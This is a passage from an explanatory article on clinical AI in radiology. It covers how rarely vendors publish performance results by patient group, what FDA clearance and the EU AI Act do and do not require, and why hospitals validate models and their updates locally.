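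*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

### What vendors publish and what the law requires

Tests by others could help hospitals that are buying a model, but few published tests report results for separate groups of patients. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 described the patients by sex, age, or race or ethnicity, and 83 reported performance for separate groups. Only 77 of those also gave the size of the groups, eight of them for race or ethnicity.

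More recent studies were not significantly more likely to report results for groups, and manufacturer-funded studies did not differ measurably from the rest. The review found only one study for each of 135 products. It does not cover work published after its search ended in November 2024. Companies may also have given regulators results that they never published, but a hospital cannot use those to judge whether a product suits its patients.

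Regulatory approval does not fill this gap. Walston and colleagues explain that clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or a CE mark in the European Union, indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but does not establish that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (2025) cites a study of 521 FDA-approved medical AI devices, more than 40% of which lacked clinical validation data.

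The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, sets data requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and suited to the geographical and practical setting in which the system is meant to work. Article 26 requires users such as hospitals to monitor the system and, where they control the input data, to make sure those data are suitable. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to allow another year.

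None of this is a test at each hospital. *ESR Essentials* (2025), practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises hospitals to validate even CE-marked products locally, with images that reflect their own protocols and patients. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI* notes that EU law does require vendors to monitor their products' clinical performance after sale.

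The rules for changing a model later depend on who changes it and how much. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will test them. For hospitals, Awais and Rehman expect local testing of a model in every case. They say a hospital may also be allowed to change the threshold, depending on the product and the hospital's own rules, but that retraining the model on local images will almost always need the vendor and a regulatory review. A hospital acting alone therefore cannot use many of the adaptation methods that researchers study.

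A hospital should also test an authorised update before using it, because an update can leave a fault in place or add a new one. US regulators are now examining whether this happened with Waymo's school-bus software. If the hospital runs the old and new versions on the same local images, it needs to review only the patients on whom they differ. For example, if the new version finds six cases that the old one missed but misses two that the old one found, it finds four more cases overall, and a doctor can look at all eight.
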